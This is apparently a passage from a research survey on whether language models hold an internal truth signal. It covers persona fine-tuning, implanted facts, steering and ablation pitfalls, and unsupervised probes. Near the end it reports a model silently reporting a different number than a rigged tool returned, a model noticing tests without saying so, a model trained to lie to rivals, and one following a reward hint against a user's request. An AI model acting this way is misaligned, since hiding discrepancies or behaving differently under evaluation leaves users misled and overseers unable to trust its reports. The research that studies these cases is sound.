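After persona fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, yet the reading for the falsehoods moved only a twentieth of the way from false to true. The misaligned model gave clearly misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions but had the largest shift. In Qwen 3 8B, the shifts were in the same order, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

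The +0.28 isn't strictly comparable with the other figures because it comes from different statements. Some of them praised people responsible for atrocities, and praise isn't true or false in the way a claim about a city's location is, so part of the shift could reflect approval. Sturgeon and colleagues also retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, and Jayabahu's results suggest that retraining alone can create differences. Sturgeon's team checked this for emergent misalignment by using the original model's probe, which gave an equal or larger shift.

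The speaker's opinion did affect the scores somewhat. False statements that the persona would have believed scored higher than those it would have rejected for all 15 personas under prompting and persona fine-tuning, and for 14 under character training. However, after persona fine-tuning, the believed falsehoods reached only 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for statements that the persona would have accepted and that are true today.

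The training had added only 0.05, so those falsehoods must have been at about 0.38 before the model took on any persona, well above the average for false statements. The probe may respond to whether people once widely believed a claim, or such claims may just be harder to judge than most falsehoods.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, seems at first to contradict this. When asked to speak as a European scholar living in 1500, models from four families called between 41% and 89% of that period's false beliefs true, against 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings shifted with the persona too. But when Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the persona's effect on the answers fell by only 0–13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% smaller effect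 would still leave that share at about 57%.

A second probe, at the position where the model gives its answer, correlated strongly with what the model said (0.82 to 0.94), but it too accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is more confident of the effect than of its mechanism.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B | Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models |
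| Speakers | 15 personas from different eras | A European scholar in 1500 |
| Position of the probe | The last token of the statement | Includes a probe where the answer appears |
| Main measure | Distance moved from false to true | Share of the effect on answers that the truth directions explain |
| Result | Little movement under role-play | The reading moves but explains little of the answers |

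The two findings are compatible, because a shift can occur for every persona and still be small compared with the distance between true and false, as it was for the historical personas. Both experiments also indicate that a model can assert a character's false beliefs while relying little on the truth direction. Any disagreement would be over how far a prompt moves the probe's reading, and settling it would require both experiments to use the same models, statements and scale. The reading also depends on where the probe is applied. Near the answer, it can pick up the "true" or "false" that the model is about to produce, while at the end of the statement it reads the activations before the model has to reply.

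A persona might also make the probe less accurate. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and warns that probes may work less well away from the default assistant. The study concerns traits rather than truth, but if truth behaves the same way, some of the shift under a persona would come from the probe becoming less accurate, not from a change in what the model represents as true. The small shifts and the weak link to the answers both fit the role-play account, in which a character's opinions need not be the model's own.

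### Facts implanted by training

Role-play makes a model speak against what it has learned, but researchers can also change what it has learned by training it on a falsehood. They can then check whether a probe still agrees with the human label. In 2025, Slocum, Minder and colleagues proposed three ways to measure how deeply a model believes such an implanted fact. They check whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, including rough numerical estimates several logical steps away. They also challenge the model and ask it to scrutinise its own claim. Finally, they use linear probes to test whether the model represents the fact as it represents genuine knowledge.

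Suppose the training documents say that a small town has five million inhabitants. A model that has only memorised this claim will repeat the figure when asked for the population, but one that treats it as true will also estimate that the town has hundreds of schools, and will give the same figure when someone questions it.

According to Sturgeon and colleagues' summary, Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, though beliefs that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain brittle. When a probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, it is following the model's training rather than the human label. That is an error if the goal is to find out what is true, but a success if the goal is to find out what the model takes to be true. We would not expect this result from a probe that merely reflected its makers' opinions.

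But the same result fits a signal for what people accept. The training documents present the falsehood as an established fact, so a model that records accepted opinion should mark it as accepted. The wider tests help a little, because merely recording that many documents contain a claim would not lead the model to use that claim in calculations. Still, a model could reason just as well from accepted opinion as from truth.

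*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* separates the facts from the speaker more directly. The experiment trained Qwen3-32B on documents saying that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted as though it believed the claim when a prompt identified it as Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller when the belief would harm the user. So training can make a model act on a false belief when it speaks as one persona, while its other behaviour stays in line with the facts. This result is about behaviour. Running a truth probe on the same model would show whether the internal truth signal also changes with the name in the prompt.

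### What this means for the charge of imposition

The most radical version of the charge was that the probe creates a distinction the model lacks. Of the evidence here, implanted facts count most against it, because the probe's reading can contradict the human label and match the model's training. The quirky models are weaker evidence. Probes of these models did pick out right answers that the models weren't giving, but the researchers had just trained the models on Alice's right answers and so had created the distinction themselves.

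On a subtler view, the activations contain the information, but the model doesn't use it to judge what is true. Ghosh's results support this for one kind of output. When a model answers as a scholar from 1500, the truth reading changes, but the answer hardly depends on it. Schouten and colleagues' intervention suggests otherwise, because shifting a premise along the truth direction also shifted the statements that follow from it. However, they measured the effect with the same direction they had used to intervene, so the result does not show whether the shift would affect what the model says.

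The model may also track what people accept rather than what is true. At least for light role-play, the personas rule out a crude form of this, in which the signal simply adopts the speaker's opinions. But they can't separate truth from what people accept today. It is both true and accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun, and Aristotle's contrary opinion doesn't help tell the two apart. The quirky addition problems are a better test because they use numbers of up to five digits and must include many sums that nobody has ever written down. Probes trained on the easy sums closed 81% of the gap on the hard ones under Bob's name, so they can't have been relying on what people have said about those sums. They could still have been detecting the verdict the model had learned to give as Alice.

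The results fit best with the suggestion that the model's own distinction overlaps only partly with true and false. The reading depends mainly on what the model has learned, but a text that denies a true premise also changes it, and a persona changes it slightly. The reading could be described as a measure of how well a statement is supported by all the evidence the model has, including the text in front of it, which is the only possible evidence about a picture the model never sees. This description doesn't cover random characters, which support nothing but can still move the reading as far as a relevant premise does.

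## What would make the signal the model's own, and whether the model uses it

A truth direction might show how well a statement is supported without affecting anything the model does, just as the sound of an engine shows how fast it is turning, but muffling the sound doesn't slow the car. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

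### Four requirements

Accuracy means that the signal mostly marks true statements as true on subjects where the model should know the answer. If beliefs help to explain why a model performs well, many of them must be right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting an unknown language, where an interpreter first assumes that speakers are right about whether it is raining, and only later works out their views on monetary policy. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, which would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. The early probes that failed on negated sentences showed that accuracy alone is not enough.

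A signal is coherent if it is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. Otherwise nobody could say what the model believed about the cup. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but a coherent signal won't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. A coherent signal can still be inaccurate about nineteenth-century Europe if it tracks what would be true had Napoleon won at Waterloo.

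Uniformity means that the same code works across subjects, which lets researchers read beliefs on subjects they have no labels for. If a model represents truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein count two codes, even if each is accurate and coherent.

To count as using the signal, the model must rely on it when producing its output, because beliefs guide what a believer does. Ying and colleagues found a general direction that was accurate and fairly uniform, but steering the model along it slightly lowered its preference for correct answers.

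### Whether one code is too much to ask

Suppose a model represents truth with two activations. They are (1,1) for true statements about cities and (−1,1) for false ones, but (−1,−1) for true statements about numbers and (1,−1) for false ones. A probe trained on cities uses only the first activation and gets every statement about numbers wrong. No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, but a later layer that multiplies the two activations gets 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Many current models contain units that multiply pairs of values, so such a model could use a single rule for both subjects even though researchers using linear probes would find two separate codes.

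In this respect, demanding a single direction is a human preference that reflects the available tools. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this. They call uniformity a "pragmatic" requirement and expect better methods to change what counts as uniform. For example, the truth of "A and B" may become readable at a later layer than the truth of A, and a method that reads each at the right layer could still count as uniform. They also allow that a model with separate signals would have beliefs in some sense, though it would not represent them in a single way.

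Some version of the demand for uniformity is worth keeping because it protects against reading a human category into the model. Without it, researchers could choose a different code for every statement. Any activations at all would then "represent" the truth, because the answers would come from the researchers' choice of code.

A common code for truth would also be useful to the model itself. To judge "Dortmund is in Germany and 37 + 15 = 52", it has to combine a judgment about geography with one about arithmetic. Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth signals arise also supports this. In their artificial texts, a model predicts better if it infers early on whether the text is truthful and uses that information to predict a later statement about a different subject.

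A fairer requirement would be that later parts of the model treat truth signals from different topics alike, however those signals are encoded. Probes alone can't show this, because it depends on how the model uses the signals. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments come close to testing it, since a direction computed from statements about cities changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words.

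### How steering can mislead

To test whether a model uses a truth signal, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. The experimenters would then shift the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommended the newspaper, its advice would depend on the signal.

Tests of this kind are harder for belief than for grammar. If experimenters change "people" from plural to singular inside a model, they can predict that "is" will become more likely than "are" to come next. The effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, accurate beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, who say different things.

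Steering can also change an answer by a route that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them pushed activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. They constructed a miniature network to show why this matters. Relabelled for truth, it works as follows. Each activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

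unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "true" if the three units sum to more than 0. Steering adds the difference of means between true and false statements, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations for each false statement.

| Statement | Activation | Units 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
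| True, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| False, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| False, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| False, first kind, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False, second kind, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network classify both false statements as true, but for the first kind it works only through unit 3, which no natural statement activates. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the network had processed the steered statement the same way as a true one.

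Grant and colleagues think steering still has some value despite this problem. An unusual activation doesn't undermine many conclusions if later layers are unaffected by the unusual part, but Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell when this condition holds. One remedy is to keep activations within their natural range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that moves activations along the curved region that natural ones occupy, rather than in a straight line.

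### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can make an important signal look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation after the removal of single heads, though it was imperfect and noisy. If a truth direction has a backup, a model that normally relies on that direction may still answer correctly after researchers remove it.

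Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation of this compensation. They studied four assistant models with 7 to 9 billion parameters labeling statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (single units in the small neural networks inside the layers) carried 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 later components that the neurons could affect, 52 opposed them and 16 reinforced them. The opposition was present before anyone intervened, and it weakened roughly in proportion as the researchers weakened the neurons' signal.

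For example, suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score for the right verdict and a later component subtracts 2 in response. Removing the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3. The ablation therefore understates the neuron's importance, even though no other component has replaced it.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero doesn't necessarily remove its information. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself does. Ahmad and colleagues got their 53–57% by swapping the two values instead, which is a better method because it keeps the neuron within its natural range.

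### Steering towards truthful answers

An early attempt to make a model more truthful by changing its activations was inference-time intervention. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA. The best probe classified 83% of the answers correctly. They then selected the heads whose probes did best and shifted their outputs each time the model generated a token:

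new output = old output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 pointing from false answers towards true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength.

They scored answers for being both truthful and informative, because a model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the difference of means as the direction, but only to 31.2% with a random direction, so the choice of direction mattered. The score of the assistant model Alpaca rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

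But α was 20 in the comparison with a random direction, so each selected head's output moved by 20 standard deviations, far outside the natural range. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text. When it only had to rank ready-made answers, its accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 28.8%, so the shift may have changed how the model phrases its answers more than which answers it favors. The effect wasn't confined to TruthfulQA, since scores also rose slightly on other question sets, such as from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions. Li, Patel and colleagues don't claim to understand what the shift does inside the model.

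Researchers may be able to read the truth perfectly from a direction that has almost no effect on a model's answers. Jayabahu tested this on the Gemma model rewarded for lying to rivals about a secret. The probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the secret without error, but steering along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. At one layer, the direction that was better for reading the truth changed the answers less effectively. The test was crude because it applied the same shift whatever the secret was. But if the model had relied on the direction, shifting it towards one value should still have made about half of its lies true by accident.

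*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Minerva-7B. It examined 25 prompts where the right answer was detectable inside the model but the model gave a wrong one. Removing the direction for the wrong word restored the right answer in 11 cases, but removing a truth probe's direction restored it in none. That failure is weak evidence by itself, since we wouldn't expect removing a truth signal to make a model more truthful. The stronger evidence is that removing the probe's direction changed the output in only 3 cases, no more than removing the direction for an unrelated word did.

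### Several directions that change the answer

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for several truth directions at once. They asked Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 14 billion parameters to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. An algorithm adjusted up to five directions, all at right angles to each other, so that adding one while the model processed a false statement produced "Yes" and removing it while the model processed a true statement produced "No". The algorithm also penalised directions that altered replies to unrelated instructions. The researchers then tested random mixtures of the directions with only positive weights. The set of all such mixtures is a cone.

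Mixtures of five directions switched 100% of the correct answers in Qwen-2.5-7B and 97% in Gemma-2-9B. Smaller models were less consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five. Only one direction in each cone overlapped with the difference of means. Yu and colleagues conclude that several directions control truth-related behaviour and the difference of means captures only part of the structure.

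The results don't show that the larger models have five truth signals. The algorithm rewarded directions for producing "Yes" when added and "No" when removed, and a direction for agreeing with the user would do both. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" made no significant difference, and some models answered "Sí" or "Nein" after steering, so the directions aren't tied to particular English words, but they could still represent agreement. A simple check would be to ask "Is this statement false?" Adding a truth direction should push the answer towards "No", while adding an agreement direction should push it towards "Yes".

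The high switching rates are also odd if the five directions are copies of one signal, since a model that lost one copy could use the other four. The removal method may be partly responsible, because it sets the component along a direction to zero, which can be a strong push rather than a neutral change, as in the neuron example.

### Truth neurons

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched for individual neurons that help models choose true answers. They gave six assistant models TruthfulQA questions with a right and a wrong answer, labelled A and B in random order. They estimated how much each neuron's activation raised the probability of the right letter and of the wrong one. They used half of the questions to select neurons that consistently favored the right letter, and the other half to check them. Then they set those neurons' activations to zero. The table shows accuracy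 before and after, in percent.

| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
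| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by less than one point. The effect of suppressing the 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is striking because they are a tiny part of the model. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode truthfulness in general, because suppressing them also lowered accuracy on the other two benchmarks in nearly every case.

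The uneven pattern across benchmarks doesn't fit that conclusion well. OLMo-2-7B was close to guessing on TruthfulQA even before suppression, so there was little truthfulness for its 655 neurons to encode. Suppressing them lowered its score on MMLU, which has four options per question, by 23 points, to barely above guessing. Those neurons may help it handle lettered options. In Mistral-Nemo, suppression lowered the TriviaQA score by 11 points and barely changed the MMLU score. Random neurons are also a weak control, because most of them do little in any given task. A better comparison would be with neurons that matter for a multiple-choice task requiring no factual knowledge, such as picking the option that contains a given word.

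### How knowledge affects the signal, and which parts write it

Vicidomini examined where the truth direction comes from in 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. He also tested whether a single direction captures more of the signal when a model knows the facts, counting a fact as known if the model completed it correctly within eight tokens. On 45 common facts that Qwen-2.5-1.5B could reproduce, the direction of greatest difference had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for a logistic regression probe. The gap was slightly wider, at 0.06, on a larger set of facts, only 32% of which the model could reproduce.

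He concludes that the truth signal spreads over more dimensions when a model's knowledge is poor, and that within each model family the gap between the two methods shrinks as models know more. His measurements don't consistently support this. The assistant version of Gemma-2-2B reproduced slightly fewer facts than the base version but had a much smaller gap (0.007 versus 0.098). The larger of two Granite models reproduced more facts than the smaller, but its gap was slightly wider. Both methods also use a single direction, so the gap between them can't show how many dimensions the signal occupies. The safer conclusion is that truth is harder to read where a model knows less.

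Vicidomini tested which parts of a model write the direction by splitting each layer's contribution between attention and the feed-forward network, a small neural network that follows attention. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention's contribution separated true from false better than the feed-forward network's in all 14 models. In most of them, attention carried an existing truth direction onwards while the feed-forward network contributed in the opposite direction.

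He then switched off the feed-forward part of the three layers after that point in nine models. Truth became easier to read in all nine, with the AUROC in TinyLlama rising from 0.57 to 0.79. Direct opposition to the truth direction explains only a little of this, since removing just the part of the feed-forward output along that direction, one layer at a time, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.014. In three models, removing the rest of the output instead made truth harder to read in later layers, which apparently turn some of that remainder back into a truth signal.

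This resembles the opposing components that Ahmad and colleagues found. Vicidomini measured how well a probe could read truth in later layers, but didn't test whether his interventions changed the models' answers. His results therefore help explain how the signal forms, but don't show whether the models use it.

### What the models seem to use

The best evidence that models use the signal comes from tasks that ask them for a verdict. In four models, swapping the values of one or two neurons between a true and a false statement removed over half of the preference for the right verdict, while keeping the neurons within their natural range. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed these neurons because their values differed most sharply between true and false statements, so in this task the signal researchers can read seems to be the one the model uses. However, the neuron they found in Llama directly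 makes "true" and "yes" more likely and "false" less likely, so it may help to produce the verdict rather than to assess the statement.

Evidence that models use the signal for tasks other than giving verdicts is much weaker. In Ying and colleagues' test, steering along the general direction slightly worsened factual answers, and removing truth directions barely changed what Ghosh's models said when speaking as a scholar from 1500. Hidden opposition or a backup might explain the removal result, but not the steering result. The best evidence of such use comes from Ravfogel and colleagues, who found that steering tended to restore a model's confidence in the correct answer after it had read two false sentences. The signal affected what the model predicted would come next even though nobody had asked for a verdict. But it may have reflected how reliable the text was rather than whether one statement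 was true.

If the signal were only a by-product, changing it would not change any answer, so the verdict experiments are evidence against that description, at least for verdicts. They don't show that the same signal affects the rest of what a model writes. A model can recall "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without first evaluating whether "Paris is the capital of France" is true. It may use a truth signal only when a task requires it to evaluate a claim, which would explain why steering works well in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

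The umbrella question would test this better than either kind of experiment, because the right advice depends on a fact that the question doesn't ask the model to judge. None of these studies ran such a test, and most of their models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models that reason through several steps before answering have more chances to check a claim before relying on it, so they may use such a signal more.

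## Whether the signal can be found and checked without human labels

Most of the probes described so far learned from sentences that people had sorted into true and false, so a sceptic can say that the sorting supplied the distinction. This objection would be weaker if an algorithm without any labels divided the sentences the same way. Marks and Tegmark's plots come close to this, because they show the directions along which activations vary most and use the labels only to colour the points. But the sentences in each dataset followed a fixed template, so truth was one of the few things that varied systematically.

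Labels also matter when researchers check a signal. To show that a detector catches lies, they need examples of lies, and they can tell a lie from an honest mistake only if they know what the model believes. They can't look that up the way they can look up a fact about Paris.

### Searching for consistency instead of labels

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If a model represents how probable it takes statements to be, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to a question should add up to one. The method works as follows, according to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*:

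1. Write out both answers to each of many yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record their activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and divide by the standard deviation, then do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference due to the last word itself.
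4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, choosing the weights that make a loss as small as possible.

For a question with the "Yes" version x⁺ and the "No" version x⁻, the loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is [0.9 − (1 − 0.1)]² + 0.1² = 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. The table compares this loss with the losses for other pairs.

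| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues assumed they could settle this afterwards by choosing the end that gives the right answer more than half the time. That requires some human knowledge of the answers, but only enough to make this one choice.

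### Why the loss fits any feature

More seriously, the loss also stays the same if we swap the two probabilities only for questions about animals, even though the probe then gives the opposite answer to every one of those questions. Using a slightly corrected, symmetrical form of the loss, Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss.

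They also proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect loss. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

We should expect a truth signal to be consistent, but a probe that answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters is also perfectly consistent. Consistency alone therefore doesn't distinguish truth from other features.

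The proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can learn the letter-count rule only if an even number of letters shifts the "Yes" activation in one direction and the "No" activation in the opposite direction. It is easy to see why a model would represent whether an answer fits its question, but there is no obvious reason for it to represent this combination of letter count and answer. Experiments are needed to show which features a real model makes available.

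### What the search finds in practice

Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with two standard methods that also use no labels, testing them on three models with 11 to 70 billion parameters. One finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and the other sorts the data into two clusters. Their main examples use the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which was given film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, the methods mostly classified the reviews correctly.

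The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The two standard methods now mostly divided the prompts by the added word. The results of contrast-consistent search varied with the probe's random starting values, but in many of the 50 runs it perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

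In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The researchers had chosen these opinions at random. All the methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. The same happened with a model tuned to follow instructions, although the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In another test, which involved sorting texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's general position but didn't give her opinion of each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search still learned Alice's opinion.

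Plots of the activations showed that the model still distinguished positive from negative reviews, but less prominently than it distinguished Alice's opinions. The methods had found whatever was most prominent. Contrast-consistent search also made predictions similar to those of the method based on the greatest variation, which does not use the rule that probabilities add up to one, so the rule seems to have contributed little.

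With ordinary prompts, the methods could separate right from wrong descriptions of a review without labels, which is evidence against the claim that labels create the distinction. But the researchers had chosen the texts, and when they changed the texts, the methods found a different distinction. Choosing what varies in a dataset can therefore partly determine which distinction a method finds, as labels do for an ordinary probe.

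The Alice example also raises the problem seen with the quirky models, that a probe might track a character's opinion rather than the facts. Training with labels pushes a probe toward the facts to some extent, whereas a search without labels will pick up a character's opinion if it is prominent enough. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same difficulty telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

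### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also let a model describe activations in words and see whether truth comes up. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this at the AI company Anthropic with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

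error = ‖h − reconstruction‖²

If a description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is worse. The researchers measure success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. This share is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. Their trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nobody tells the models which sentences are true or which properties to mention.

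In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate technique for tracing the causes of an output supported this explanation.

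The descriptions also referred to deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The case suggests a model can register a conflict without mentioning it, but registering a conflict between two numbers is not evidence of a general truth signal.

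The researchers also studied whether a model believes it is being tested. They acknowledge that nobody can observe this belief directly, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as one would expect. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and tended to mention it less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions mentioned testing for more than 5% of the transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never said that it suspected a test.

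They also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects the output. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activations and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after random steering. But its original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and apparently did not recur in the public version of the model.

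The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, it named a source that a passage on Korean historical records did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they can't look up whether a description such as "the model knows this is wrong" is accurate.

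The verbaliser is also a capable language model. If an activation represents the sentence "Paris is in Japan", the verbaliser could infer that the sentence is false and include that in its output, even if the original model had not classified it as false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains.

### Words the model is disposed to say

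*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. Its method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final-layer activations at the same token and at later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand texts, then applies the model's rule for turning final activations into next-token scores. This gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, and comparing an activation with these directions produces a ranked list of words.

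These words often include steps that the model doesn't write down. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the middle layers. Replacing the component for "spider" with one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the experiment closest to the question of truth, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer. When that start contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital, words such as "false", "despite" and "although" were common in the lists for both the assistant and its base model. The association with "false" came from the model's own tendency to produce the word, not from a label that researchers had attached to these activations.

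However, the same words appeared when the researchers made the assistant choose an option it would otherwise have rejected on a question with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. "False" may therefore signal a conflict with the model's own answer. On simple factual questions that the model can answer correctly, an answer that conflicts with its own would also be false.

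A model can also use information without representing the word for it. When the experimenters swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations of a model reading a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model correctly predicted that an adjective would come next, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lists only when a question asked for the part of speech.

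If truth works the same way, the word "true" might appear in the lists only when someone asks the model to judge a statement. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same statements twice, once with a request to judge them and once with a request to continue the text.

### Whether human words bring human categories back

Both Anthropic methods work without sorting sentences in advance, but their results are in human words. The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. Some of the word lists it produces make no sense to the researchers. If a model sorted statements by one of the alien concepts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss, the lens might show only loosely related words.

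There is direct evidence that the training objective alone doesn't make the natural language autoencoders' descriptions readable. In some early runs without preliminary training, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted through later training.

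Human concepts therefore enter at the starting point, through a model that learned them from human text. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so much of the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than in a code hidden in the wording.

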